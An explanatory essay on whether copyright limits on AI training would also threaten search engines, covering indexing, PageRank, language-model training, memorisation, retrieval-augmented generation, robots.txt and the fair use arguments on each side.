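# Would copyright limits on AI training also threaten search engines and web indexing?

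## What search engines and AI developers copy from the web

Search engines and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) both copy web pages in bulk, usually without asking permission. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, so a law or court ruling that restricts copying for AI training could also restrict the copying that web search depends on. Whether it would depends partly on the legal wording and partly on which copies each kind of service makes, which it keeps, and what it shows users.

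### A page in a search engine

A search engine starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Google's guide for website owners divides the rest of the work into indexing and serving results. Google's crawler, Googlebot, downloads text, images and video. Google also opens each page in a recent version of the Chrome browser and runs the page's code, because many sites load their text that way. It then analyses the wording, the title and the image descriptions, groups near-identical pages, and picks one to represent each group. Google leaves some pages out of its index, so it copies a good deal of material that never appears in search results. Google says the index contains hundreds of billions of pages and other items.

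Google's founders, Brin and Page, described the storage in more detail in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, written when Google was still a university project. Their prototype covered 24 million pages. One program compressed every fetched page and stored its full HTML, meaning its text and formatting code, in a repository. Another program read the repository and turned each page into a list of "hits", each recording a word, its position, its approximate font size and its capitalisation. Sorting the hits by word instead of by page produced a keyword index, a stored table of which words occur on which pages.

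A tiny web shows how the table works. Suppose it has three pages of one sentence each:

- Page 1: The council closed the old bridge.
- Page 2: Engineers repaired the bridge in May.
- Page 3: The council elected a new mayor in May.

A section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, *A first take at building an inverted index*, gives the standard recipe. Collect the documents, split them into words, reduce the words to a common form (so that "closed" becomes "close"), then sort the list by word and merge the repeats. Leaving out "the", "a" and "in", the result is this:

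| Word | Page (position on the page) |
|---|---|
| bridge | 1 (6th), 2 (4th) |
| close | 1 (3rd) |
| council | 1 (2nd), 3 (2nd) |
| elect | 3 (3rd) |
| engineer | 2 (1st) |
| May | 2 (6th), 3 (8th) |
| mayor | 3 (6th) |
| new | 3 (5th) |
| old | 1 (5th) |
| repair | 2 (2nd) |

When someone searches for "council bridge", the engine looks up two rows of its index instead of rereading the pages. The row for "council" lists pages 1 and 3, the row for "bridge" lists pages 1 and 2, and only page 1 is in both.

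A search for "May" is harder, since pages 2 and 3 both match and something has to decide their order. Google's original answer was PageRank, a score that depends on links. For a page A, with pages T₁ to Tₙ linking to it, Brin and Page defined it as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

where C(T) is the number of links on page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. If some outside page with a score of 4 and two outgoing links points to page 3, then page 3 scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.85. Page 2, with no links pointing to it, scores 0.15 and goes second. The wording of the pages plays no part in this sum.

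The searcher sees a title, a link and usually a snippet, the short extract shown beside the link. The engine needs stored page text to produce the snippet. The table above could not supply a proper one for page 1, because it has lost both uses of "the" and the ending of "closed". A search index is therefore only partly like the index at the back of a book, which lists only words and page numbers. A table that kept every word in its original form and position would hold enough to reconstruct the page's text, and Brin and Page's prototype kept the whole page anyway. The judge in the American antitrust case over Google's search business also defined a search index in terms of pages, as "a database of publicly available web pages" that an engine can return in answer to a query, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

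### The same page in AI training

Training means adjusting a model's numerical weights by running copied text or images through it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the process step by step for generative models, which produce new text, images or sound. The process begins with a crawler, much as search does, but often someone other than the AI developer runs the crawler.

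The best-known shared source is Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and gives the results away. Its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched in two weeks and totalling 360 tebibytes uncompressed, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The Copyright Office notes that scraped collections, including Common Crawl, made up 82 per cent of the weighted mix on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. Common Crawl also publishes maps of the links between sites, which search-optimisation specialists consult, and its staff have used the archive to measure how readable websites are for people with poor eyesight. When its crawler copies a page, nobody can tell from the copy whether it will be used in a link map or a chatbot.

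AI developers also license some text, take some from their own users, and in some cases have downloaded whole books from pirate libraries.

Developers next use automated tools to filter out most of the error messages, spam and duplicates in raw web text. The makers of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images, discarded 90 per cent of the 50 billion image-and-text pairs they started with. Developers then clean the remaining pages by removing fragments such as "next" buttons and "Read more…". Cleaning sometimes also removes the author's name and the copyright notice. Developers often combine several such collections into one, and may include favoured ones, such as Wikipedia, more than once.

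Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. (A search engine also splits text into words, but it does so to look them up later.) The developer copies the dataset to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software compares that prediction with the token that really does. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the usual measure of error is

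L = −Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

the sum running over every token after the first. Take page 1 again. Given "The council closed the old", an untrained or poorly trained model might put the chance of "bridge" at 2 per cent, which adds 3.9 to the error. The software changes each weight very slightly in the direction that makes "bridge" likelier. If the probability reached 10 per cent, the contribution would fall to 2.3. The same thing happens for the other tokens on the page, and then for billions of other pages. The developer has no interest in page 1 as such. The purpose is to arrive at weights that reflect general patterns, for instance that councils close bridges and schools more often than they close sentences.

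By the end of training, page 1 has been copied into the raw crawl, the filtered dataset, the training storage and, briefly, the memory of the training machines. The copy in memory soon disappears, but the others can remain. The Copyright Office cites public reporting that major developers often keep their datasets for later projects. The model's weights also remain after training. Someone using the finished model sees only the text it generates.

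Models occasionally reproduce text they were trained on. Researchers call this memorisation, and they disagree about how much it matters. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are just strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships, and that verbatim output is a rare fault which developers work to prevent. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000, so the model cannot contain all of its training data.

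That argument rules out complete storage, but there is direct evidence of partial storage. One study found that GPT-J, a fairly small language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of a training set of more than 200 million documents. Another tested Meta's Llama 3 on the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and it then gave each remaining word more than 90 per cent. Nobody would predict those words from general English. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann seem right to reconcile the argument with this evidence by saying that learned patterns can be very abstract or very specific, and that the most specific ones are the training text itself. Duplicates in the dataset make memorisation more likely.

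### Search engines train models as well

Indexing and training overlap in a modern search engine. The keyword table fails, for example, on the query "bridge shut", because page 1 uses "closed" instead of "shut". Google lists several AI systems that address this kind of problem. RankBrain relates words to concepts, neural matching compares the concepts in queries with those in pages, and BERT, a language model, interprets how combinations of words change meaning. Google's *How AI powers great search results* names all three as systems that help rank results. Google still uses PageRank alongside them.

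Much of this relies on embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. With only two numbers per text, "bridge shut" might become (0.8, 0.6), page 1 (0.6, 0.8) and page 3 (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.96 for page 1 and 0 for page 3, so page 1 ranks higher even though it lacks one of the searcher's two words. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Google's RankEmbed works this way, with one vector for the query and one for the document. Notes from a call about Google's ranking signals, published online by the U.S. Department of Justice, list RankEmbed as one of the company's primary "LLM-trained" (large language model) signals. Google combines it with other signals, such as how often users click on a page, into a single score.

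Google's researchers trained the original BERT on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. This is training on copied prose in the same sense as above, even though BERT doesn't write answers. For RankEmbed, Search Engine Roundtable's report on a September 2025 court opinion mentions 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters, but not page text. Still, engineers can hardly train a model to turn pages into vectors without giving it pages. How much of the web Google used to train RankEmbed, and whether it could do without that material, is not public.

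### Retrieval-augmented generation

Generative models are also used in search through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to write from. A model's weights are fixed when training stops, so without such documents it cannot supply yesterday's news. The Copyright Office describes two versions of RAG. In one, the developer copies material into a database in advance, as the researchers who coined the term did when they downloaded Wikipedia and cut it into 100-word chunks. In the other, the system queries a search engine or website when the user asks. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for example, can write its own queries, send them to Brave Search, retrieve the full text of the top results and answer from those.

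On the three-page web, a user might ask whether the old bridge is open. The system retrieves pages 1 and 2 and places their text in the model's prompt, and the model writes, "The council closed the bridge, but engineers repaired it in May, so it may have reopened." The answer draws on both pages, and the user may see no reason to visit either. The model could write it without having been trained on either page, so a ban on training with those pages would not change the answer unless it also covered retrieval.

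The retrieved text is itself a copy. It may last only until the system finishes its answer, but many chat systems keep the conversation history, and the retrieved pages can stay in it.

### Three services for testing a rule

Real search engines combine all of these techniques. Separating them into three simplified services makes it easier to see what a given restriction would affect. A **keyword index** uses no machine learning. A **trained ranking model** is a machine-learning model that learns partly from page text and orders search results, but doesn't generate text. An **AI answer** is text that a generative model writes in reply to a search, drawing on retrieved pages.

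| Service | Copies made | Copies kept | Text shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | Fetched page; stored page; list of words and positions | Page text for snippets; the index | Title, link and snippet |
| Trained ranking model | All of the above, plus training datasets and brief copies in memory during training | Page text; the index; model weights; page vectors; perhaps the dataset | Title, link and snippet |
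| AI answer | Crawled pages; training datasets for the generative model; retrieved text placed in the prompt | The index or retrieval database; model weights; often the dataset; sometimes retrieved text in the chat history | Newly written text, often with links, and at times passages close or identical to a source |

A searcher could not tell the first service from the second, since both return a list of links with extracts. But the developers of the second and third services have both trained models on other people's pages. A rule against such training would therefore apply to those two services and not to the first. A rule based on what the public gets to read would treat the third service differently from the other two, and a rule based only on bulk copying would apply to all three.

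### The basic law

The most relevant part of copyright law here is the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make or authorise copies. It can cover temporary digital copies. In the United States, a copy counts if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". American appeals courts have held that software loaded into a computer's working memory meets this test and that a video buffer lasting 1.2 seconds does not. The Copyright Office concludes that assembling a training dataset from copyrighted works clearly involves the reproduction right, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute the point. Deleting the dataset afterwards makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to a search engine's repository, so both industries need a legal basis for their copying.

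The two main kinds of legal permission to copy web pages are licences and exceptions. A licence is permission from the copyright owner, who can refuse it, charge for it or attach conditions. An exception is a legal rule that permits certain copying whether or not the owner agrees. The difference matters in practice for a service that handles billions of pages, because it cannot negotiate with every site.

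The American exception is fair use, a defence that the copier has to prove and that courts judge case by case. The statute lists four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

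Under the first fair use factor, courts give weight to whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. No factor decides a case alone. The Supreme Court has held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, and the Copyright Office therefore wants the different uses in AI development and deployment, such as initial training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), considered separately. In principle, an American court can treat two identical copies of a web page differently if they were made for different purposes.

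Several other legal systems have a text and data mining (TDM) exception, a statutory rule that allows copying without a licence for automated analysis of digital text and data. The analysis must produce information, such as patterns or correlations. Whether building a search index counts as mining under the European Union's definition is a separate question. Some TDM exceptions allow rightsholders to opt their works out, often through a machine-readable notice.

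The notice most sites already have is robots.txt, a text file listing which pages crawlers may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, later wrote it up as an internet standard. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /council/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

This closes one section of the site to a crawler named ExampleBot and leaves the whole site open to all others. Under the standard, a crawler looks for rules under its own name and, if there are none, uses those marked with an asterisk. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it must treat the entire site as closed.

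"Must" here describes what a crawler has to do to comply with the standard. The file does not block a crawler that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization", and they advise site owners who want real access control to use something like a password. Any legal duty to obey the file has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute that gives effect to machine-readable opt-outs.

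The protocol also regulates only what crawlers fetch, not how the material is used. Its rules apply to crawlers by name, and the standard has no instruction for "index this but do not train on it", though some companies now offer a separate name for training that a site can refuse. Blocking a crawler also does not guarantee that a page will stay out of search results. Brin and Page pointed out that their engine could return pages it had never fetched, because it indexed the text of other sites' links to them.

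## The case that restricting training would reach search

People who warn that limits on AI training would also hit search engines seldom set out the whole of their reasoning. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. Search engines and AI developers both need to copy whole works, in bulk, without a licence.
2. Search engines may do so largely because of the same copyright rules that AI developers rely on.
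3. If courts or legislators narrow those rules to stop training, the effects will not stop at training.

People who argue that limits on training would also reach search disagree about how much harm would follow. The boldest claim is that search engines would be illegal. A more moderate one is that running a search engine would become riskier and more expensive, especially for newcomers. The most cautious is that search would survive but the limits would harm related activities, such as web archiving, research that mines large bodies of text, and training the models that rank search results.

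The first premise is hard to dispute, since search engines and AI developers both have to copy a page before they can use it, and neither could practically ask permission first. If agreeing terms with each of the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 release cost only $10 of somebody's time, which is surely too low, the total would be $402 million before any owner was paid. The other two premises need more support.

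### What indexing and training have in common

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, relies heavily on the second premise. In its *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026), Joe Mullin recalls that copyright owners once attacked search engines as infringement machines, and that American courts accepted copying for indexing as fair use. Mullin argues that training belongs to the same tradition because developers copy texts to extract statistical relationships, not to republish them.

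The law professor Matthew Sag has worked since 2009 on the principle behind this comparison, which he calls non-expressive use. A use is non-expressive when a machine copies a work without passing its original expression on to a human audience. Copyright protects the way authors express something but not the facts or ideas in it. On Sag's theory, copying normally harms authors because the public gets their expression from somebody else. If a machine copies a work only to extract information about it, and no human reads the copy, the public receives none of the expression and the usual harm does not arise. According to Sag, essentially this argument won the cases on search engines, plagiarism detection, reverse engineering and computational analysis that came before generative AI.

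In the three-page web used earlier, the keyword index recorded where "bridge" stood on page 1, and training made the model more likely to predict the word there. Both processes captured something about the page's wording without anyone reading it. Cory Doctorow, a novelist who also advises EFF, takes much the same view in the Pluralistic newsletter post *IP can't save you from AI*, which describes training as scraping the web, analysing the files and publishing the analysis.

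Generative models make the theory harder to apply because they are built to produce expression, and some of their output is text they trained on. The U.S. Department of Justice offered one answer on 1 September 2026, in a filing to the New York court hearing the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. It argued that training and each output are separate uses of a work, so a court should judge training without considering the model's later output.

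Sag agrees with most of the filing but finds this part too categorical. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories closely reproducing J. K. Rowling's characters, plots and wording. He thinks it would be very artificial to call those stories irrelevant to the copying that made them possible. He would therefore analyse training and output separately, but let courts consider how a developer handles outputs when they judge the training. He expects large commercial models to pass, since a model that reliably reconstructed its training data would be "a catastrophically expensive photocopier".

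EFF and Chamber of Progress, a coalition of technology companies, are more confident still. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) cites MIT research to argue that each work matters less to any output as the training set grows. That may well be true of a typical work, but the argument is weaker for a famous sentence that appears in thousands of documents, like the one from Chomsky that Llama 3 could complete almost word for word.

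Sag's concession means that courts could reach different results for search engines and AI developers. On his theory, a trained ranking model is easier to defend than a keyword index with snippets, because a snippet shows the public a little of the author's expression, while a ranking model only puts links in order. A court could rule against a chatbot's developer because of what the chatbot writes, without affecting ranking models. If the court instead ruled that training needs a licence whatever the model produces, ranking models would be much harder to exempt.

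In Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*, a reply to the Copyright Office, EFF also argues more broadly that courts routinely treat copying to build new technology as highly transformative, and lists search engines alongside video games and mobile apps. This argument covers generative models more comfortably than non-expressive use does, because it doesn't depend on what the public gets to read. But search engines would still have a defence if courts rejected this broader principle and kept non-expressive use.

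### How a limit on training could spread

The third premise is the most contentious, and it could prove true in at least three ways. First, courts could narrow fair use itself. In *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, Mike Masnick writes on Techdirt, the technology blog he founded, that a ruling against training would "blow a hole in fair use protections" for search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and research mining. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, warn of effects on billions of people who have no part in the lawsuits, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. They published this on 30 October, the day EFF filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation on how a fair use ruling would affect people worldwide.

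These warnings are rather general. The August brief from EFF and Chamber of Progress is more useful because it addresses two specific rules that authors asked a California court to adopt in a case over the Mosaic language models.

The authors' first proposal was that a developer should have no fair use defence unless it licensed or otherwise lawfully acquired every copy in its training data. EFF and Chamber of Progress object that large open datasets inevitably include some infringing copies, so anyone who used one would be exposed to liability, even if somebody else had compiled it. They cite a finding that at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl. Their concern here is with AI research, but the same condition would also prevent search engines from safely crawling the open web, because people often post pirated stories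 and photographs on websites and a crawler cannot tell which pages contain them.

The other proposal concerned market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by helping to produce works that compete with theirs, even if those works copy nothing. The brief draws on an appeals court's approval of Google's searchable archive of scanned books. The court accepted that a snippet might occasionally give a reader the one fact they wanted and so cost the author a sale, but it did not count that loss against Google because copyright does not cover facts. If courts began to count such losses, the council's local newspaper would have a complaint against the search engine when someone searched for "bridge repaired", read in a snippet that engineers did the work in May, and had no need to open page 2.

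Either rule could plausibly reach search, but courts could limit it to generative models. American appeals courts have also approved search engines' copying, and their decisions bind the trial judges below them, so a single trial judge who ruled against OpenAI could not undo them. Search would be at risk if a full appeals court or the Supreme Court later adopted the reasoning in terms broad enough to cover it.

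A limit on training could also spread to search through legislation, since a statute can override all of those precedents at once. Doctorow thinks a law against training would do great collateral damage to search engines, the Oxford English Dictionary and the Internet Archive, which all depend on collecting and analyzing material without a license. He writes in Pluralistic that drafting a law to stop scraping for training while leaving benign scraping alone is "much, much harder" than many people angry about AI think, and "may actually be impossible".

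His evidence is 25 years of watching internet policy go wrong. He does not work through a draft law, and in an earlier post, Pluralistic's *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, he allows that readers may think they could write one. Still, the three test services show some of the difficulty. A ban on copying works "for automated analysis" would cover even a keyword index. A ban on copying "to train a machine-learning model" would spare the keyword index but not the trained ranking model. Search would remain legal, but someone who typed "bridge shut" might again fail to find the page that says "closed". A ban limited to generative models avoids that problem but leaves it unclear how to treat Common Crawl, whose staff make their copies before anyone knows what the copies are for.

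Website owners could also bring about the same result without any change in the law of fair use, by shutting out crawlers altogether. A robots.txt file needs only two lines to turn every crawler away:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Noble, who works for EFF, wrote in June 2026 that website operators increasingly say they must block the bots that collect material for AI. She added that journalists, security researchers, price-comparison services and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) report that the amount of openly available information has already fallen measurably, and that owners are more likely to withhold their more valuable material.

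The legal question is whether such refusals should bind anyone. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, EFF opposed proposals for signals that would let a site object to particular uses of its pages. EFF believes these would have given site owners a veto over both AI training and web search, and says it helped defeat the worst parts, at least for now. In a similar dispute, Judge Sidney Stein in December 2025 dismissed a claim that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing digital locks by ignoring robots.txt, which he compared to a "keep off the grass" sign. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) welcomes the ruling. The group, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues that the opposite result would have let website owners block fair use. It would rather have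 sites sue over actual damage, such as the overload that blocked users from a university library's catalogue in North Carolina in December 2024.

Blocking threatens open crawling, but it is doubtful evidence for the third premise. Much of it has happened partly because American developers were training without licences. Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe rights holders who feel exploited and are putting up their own defences. An owner who could forbid training by law might have less reason to block every crawler. But if the only objection the law enforced were a blanket refusal, owners would use it. The effect on search therefore depends on how precisely the law lets owners object.

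### Illegal, expensive, or merely worse

Doctorow comes closest to the boldest conclusion. In Pluralistic he writes that copyright must permit transient copies for factual analysis, since otherwise "every search engine would be illegal". This is an argument about what the law already allows. It would hold as a prediction only if a court or legislature stopped permitting copying for analysis in general. It also understates the copying that search engines do. They keep page text to make snippets, so a right to make only transient copies would already be too narrow for them. Mullin is more cautious. He says that machine learning could be under threat, along with the text and data mining that supports research in science and medicine. He treats the legality of search as settled and uses it as a reason to permit training.

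The moderate conclusion, that search would become riskier and dearer, does not require anyone to lose in court. American law normally lets a judge or jury award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Imagine a new search company whose index includes 1 million such works. At the lowest of those rates, losing would cost it $750 million. If a muddled ruling on training led its lawyers to put the chance of losing at 5 per cent, the expected cost would be

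0.05 × $750 million = $37.5 million

which is enough to put off many investors. Google could live with a risk of that size.

A related claim is that a duty to license training data would entrench the largest companies. EFF argued in February 2025 that only firms with their own material, or the money to license other people's, could keep building models. It gives the example of Getty Images, which sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards launched a generator trained on its own library. It also cites Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up that asked the owner of Westlaw for a licence, was refused, and closed under the burden of the lawsuit that followed. In its filing, which Masnick quotes approvingly, the Justice Department warns that licensing fees could leave the biggest technology companies with an oligopoly and would mainly subsidise old media companies.

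EFF's claim that nobody could find and pay all the owners is in some tension with its claim that only the giants could afford to. The two are compatible if, as Sag expects, licences become available for concentrated collections such as Reddit's but never for the trillions of words scattered over the rest of the web. Developers would then have only the data they owned or could buy in large blocks, which would favour big firms. Free data could easily be worth more to those firms than protection from rivals, which would explain why they resist licensing. The claim that licensing would entrench big firms is fairly convincing for generative AI, but applying it to search requires the third premise, that the licensing duty would extend to indexing.

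The evidence is best for the most cautious conclusion. EFF cites studies finding that research by text and data mining is more common in countries that protect it from copyright claims. Those countries may also have richer universities, so the association does not prove that the law is the cause, but it is what one would expect if researchers cannot get permission to use millions of documents. Authors Alliance says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) that upholding the ruling against Ross would hamper researchers who build new tools. These harms could occur even if every search engine stayed online. Of the three kinds of related activity, only the trained ranking model is part of search as people now use it. It is probably these groups' best example, though none of them emphasizes it.

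### The interests behind the argument

Many of those who make this argument have money at stake. EFF and Chamber of Progress disclose that many of the Chamber's partners develop or sell generative AI. The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed by three trade associations, supports the defendants in the same case. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, uses the search comparison in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, which describes search developers as copying pages and analysing the copies.

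Google runs the largest search engine and also trains AI models, so it has an interest in both. Southern (2026), in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*, reports that the company wants training on the public web to remain fair use and points to opt-out controls, takedowns and paid deals for specialised content. This position defends training, but a further argument is needed to show that restricting it would threaten search. Google is also less permissive about copying from its own pages. Authors Alliance notes that in December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a scraping company, for bypassing the system that protects its search results from bots.

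The library groups have a different stake, because libraries build searchable indexes of their collections and serve researchers who mine those collections. The Library Copyright Alliance, whose partners are the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries, often works with the same allies. It filed the *Emmerich v. Particle Media Amicus Brief* (2026) jointly with EFF, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and others. The joint brief is evidence of an alliance, but it is not enough to conclude that the libraries predict the end of search.

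Commercial interest is a reason to check the third premise carefully, but not everyone who accepts it is commercially motivated. Masnick distrusts the motives of both OpenAI and the Justice Department. Doctorow thinks AI art is bad and wants unions to have stronger bargaining rights so they can protect artists from film studios and other employers that hope to replace them with AI. He opposes a new right to control AI training partly because he expects publishers and studios to make artists sign it away.

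## The case that search and training can be separated

Copyright owners who object to AI training often want search engines to copy their pages, because readers find those pages through search. In their view, courts and legislators can distinguish indexing from training by the purpose and results of the copying, so rules that protect one need not protect the other.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group for copyright owners, took this position in an October brief to the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases. It argues that AI training has no transformative purpose, that owners already sell training licences, and that the decisions on Google's book search and on image search engines concerned something different. It adds that earlier fair use cases may guide a court but do not determine the result, even where the technology is similar. If so, a judgment against OpenAI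 would not determine the result for a search engine, but search engines could also rely less on the cases they have won.

Owners and their allies rely on five differences between search and generative AI: purpose, output, effect on the market, use of expression, and consent.

### Purpose

A search engine copies a web page so that people can find it, while the developer of a generative model copies the page so that the model can write other things. The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, told the Copyright Office that courts have generally refused to excuse copying that does not comment on the original or "at least point to" it, with a few exceptions such as copying to make software compatible. American music publishers said that a developer who copies songs to make a model that produces songs has much the same purpose as the songwriters. The Supreme Court helped this argument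 in 2023, when it held that adding new expression does not by itself make a use transformative.

Search engines also have a better reason to copy whole works. A search engine can only find text it has indexed, whereas omitting one page from a language model's training data would have no noticeable effect. The Copyright Office agrees that copying entire works is harder to justify for AI training than for book search, though it accepts that large models may need whole works in bulk.

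The argument from purpose is hard to apply to many generative models because they have no single purpose. The Copyright Office imagines a developer who trains a model on copies of *The Big Sleep* in several languages, and whose model then translates emails and corrects grammar. The Office finds it hard to see this use as anything but transformative, and concludes that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. Purpose therefore distinguishes search engines from song generators much more clearly than from general chatbots.

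Of the three test services, the keyword index has the clearest purpose, because it only finds pages. The trained ranking model also helps find pages, but the argument that it needs to copy any particular page is weaker. A search engine must process a page to rank it, but its engineers could train the model on other pages. The purpose of an AI answer depends largely on the question. The Copyright Office thinks retrieval-augmented generation is less likely to be transformative when it summarises or abridges works such as news articles than when it supplies links. For example, an answer telling someone that the council has closed the bridge serves the same purpose as the newspaper report did.

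### Output

A search engine gives users a link and an extract, and they have to open the page for the rest, whereas a chatbot gives them a finished answer. The Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office that Google's book search had "significant safeguards" against replacing the books. The service showed at most three snippets of a book for any search, each about an eighth of a page long. Google turned snippets off for cookbooks and dictionaries, where one snippet might be all the reader needed.

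Counting copied words helps owners less. Page 1 is only six words long, so an ordinary snippet would reproduce all of it, whereas the AI answer in the earlier example reported the news in different words. The Copyright Office accepts that most AI outputs contain no protected expression from the training data, and developers can filter prompts and answers to catch some of those that do. But users can sometimes get far more of a memorised work out of a model than Google's snippets would have shown them, and the parties to current lawsuits disagree about how well the filters work.

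A keyword index with short snippets does well on this test, and a trained ranking model does even better, as it did on Sag's theory. But calling a service "search" is not enough. An American appeals court refused to treat the property site Zillow's searchable database of full-size photographs as transformative, because the photographs served the same purpose there as elsewhere. An AI answer is most at risk when it closely follows the pages it retrieved. An answer that doesn't may still leave readers with no need to open those pages, but then the complaint is about lost readers, not copied words.

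### Market

The New York Times complained to the Copyright Office that AI products offer "expressive, satisfying summaries" that spare people a visit to the publisher's site. The National Association of Broadcasters described an AI system that reproduced a local station's news stories nearly word for word. A search result can also answer a question by itself, but it at least gives the reader a link to the source.

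The Copyright Office would also count market dilution as harm, though it admits that this is "uncharted territory". Its example is AI-written romance novels that reduce sales of the human-written ones a model trained on. Search engines do not produce competing novels, so the theory does not seem to apply to them.

Bruni explains in *Training on Trial* why generative AI strains fair use. In earlier technology cases, a transformative use was more likely to serve a different market from the original, so the first factor (the purpose of the use) and the fourth (its effect on the market) tended to favor the same side. But a generative model can have a new purpose and still take customers from the original.

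In a reply that Techdirt reposted, EFF considers it pure speculation that readers of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels would buy random romances instead of books by an author they love. Even if some did, EFF says, fair use has never counted competition from new works that copy nothing. The first point is reasonable for famous authors but less convincing for writers of cheap airport thrillers.

Copyright owners also count lost licence fees as harm, and a market for AI licences already exists. Shutterstock, a stock photography company, reportedly made $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. But this argument could hurt search too. Anyone who relies on fair use avoids a fee, so courts count only losses in licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". As more publishers sell licences for machine learning, a market in licences to train ranking models could also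 come to look reasonable. Owners might then argue that a search developer should have bought a licence, even though a ranking model doesn't replace anyone's article. A keyword index is less exposed to this argument because it involves no training. AI answers are exposed both to this argument and to the complaint that they replace the original articles.

### Use of expression

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told the Copyright Office that AI companies seek out books "precisely because of their expressive content". The Association of American Publishers said that training extracts only the words an author chose and their order, not ideas or facts. On this view, training teaches a model how writers put sentences together, whereas a search index records only where a word such as "bridge" occurs.

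The publishers overstate their case, since a chatbot can answer factual questions about a book in words that don't appear in the book. The Copyright Office accepts the more moderate point that language models, which train on examples hundreds of thousands of tokens long, absorb how authors select and arrange words across whole documents. It therefore rejects the claim that training is inherently non-expressive. The film studios' association adds that courts have never recognised a doctrine of non-expressive use.

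Still, the real difference between a search index and a generative model is how each is used. A search engine uses the positions of words to find a page, while a generative model writes text using what it has learned. Comparing what they store is misleading, because a full enough index could reproduce its pages exactly and a language model usually cannot. Sag and two other law professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, told the Copyright Office that what a model takes from its training data is "uncopyrightable abstractions and associations". If they are right, the objection has to rest on the text the model then produces.

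The Copyright Office quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues against comparing training to human reading because training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". The Office explains that people remember what they read imperfectly, while developers make perfect copies and produce a model that can write at superhuman speed. This is a good reply to the idea that a model is just another reader, but it doesn't distinguish training from search, because no human could read and index the web either.

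The trained ranking model fares badly under this test. BERT is useful in ranking because of what it learned from other people's prose, so a law against learning from expression would cover it. The Copyright Office's narrower wording denies the "non-expressive" label to training when the resulting model generates expressive content or might reproduce copyrighted text, and a model that only ranks pages does neither. But Katherine Lee and colleagues told the Office that the defence fails for a dataset once somebody uses it to train a generative model, even if others use the same dataset for models that generate nothing. A company that trained its ranking model and its chatbot on one dataset might therefore have trouble defending that dataset.

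### Consent

Few websites have a contract with a search engine, but owners say they accept search crawling because it brings visitors, which AI training does not. The Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office that an owner may want search engines to scrape a work "so they can be found on the internet" without wanting AI developers to do the same. It complained that robots.txt is a poor way to express that preference, because a site that uses the file to refuse AI crawlers may also shut out search engines.

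The argument from consent is legally incomplete. Fair use needs no consent, so consent cannot settle whether a use is fair. EFF says in Techdirt that owners have no right to control fair uses, and "that's kind of the point". Silence is also doubtful evidence of agreement. A photographer whose picture appears on somebody else's website cannot edit that site's robots.txt file, so the lack of a refusal there doesn't show what the photographer wants. The Copyright Office raises this problem about opting out of AI training, but it applies equally to search.

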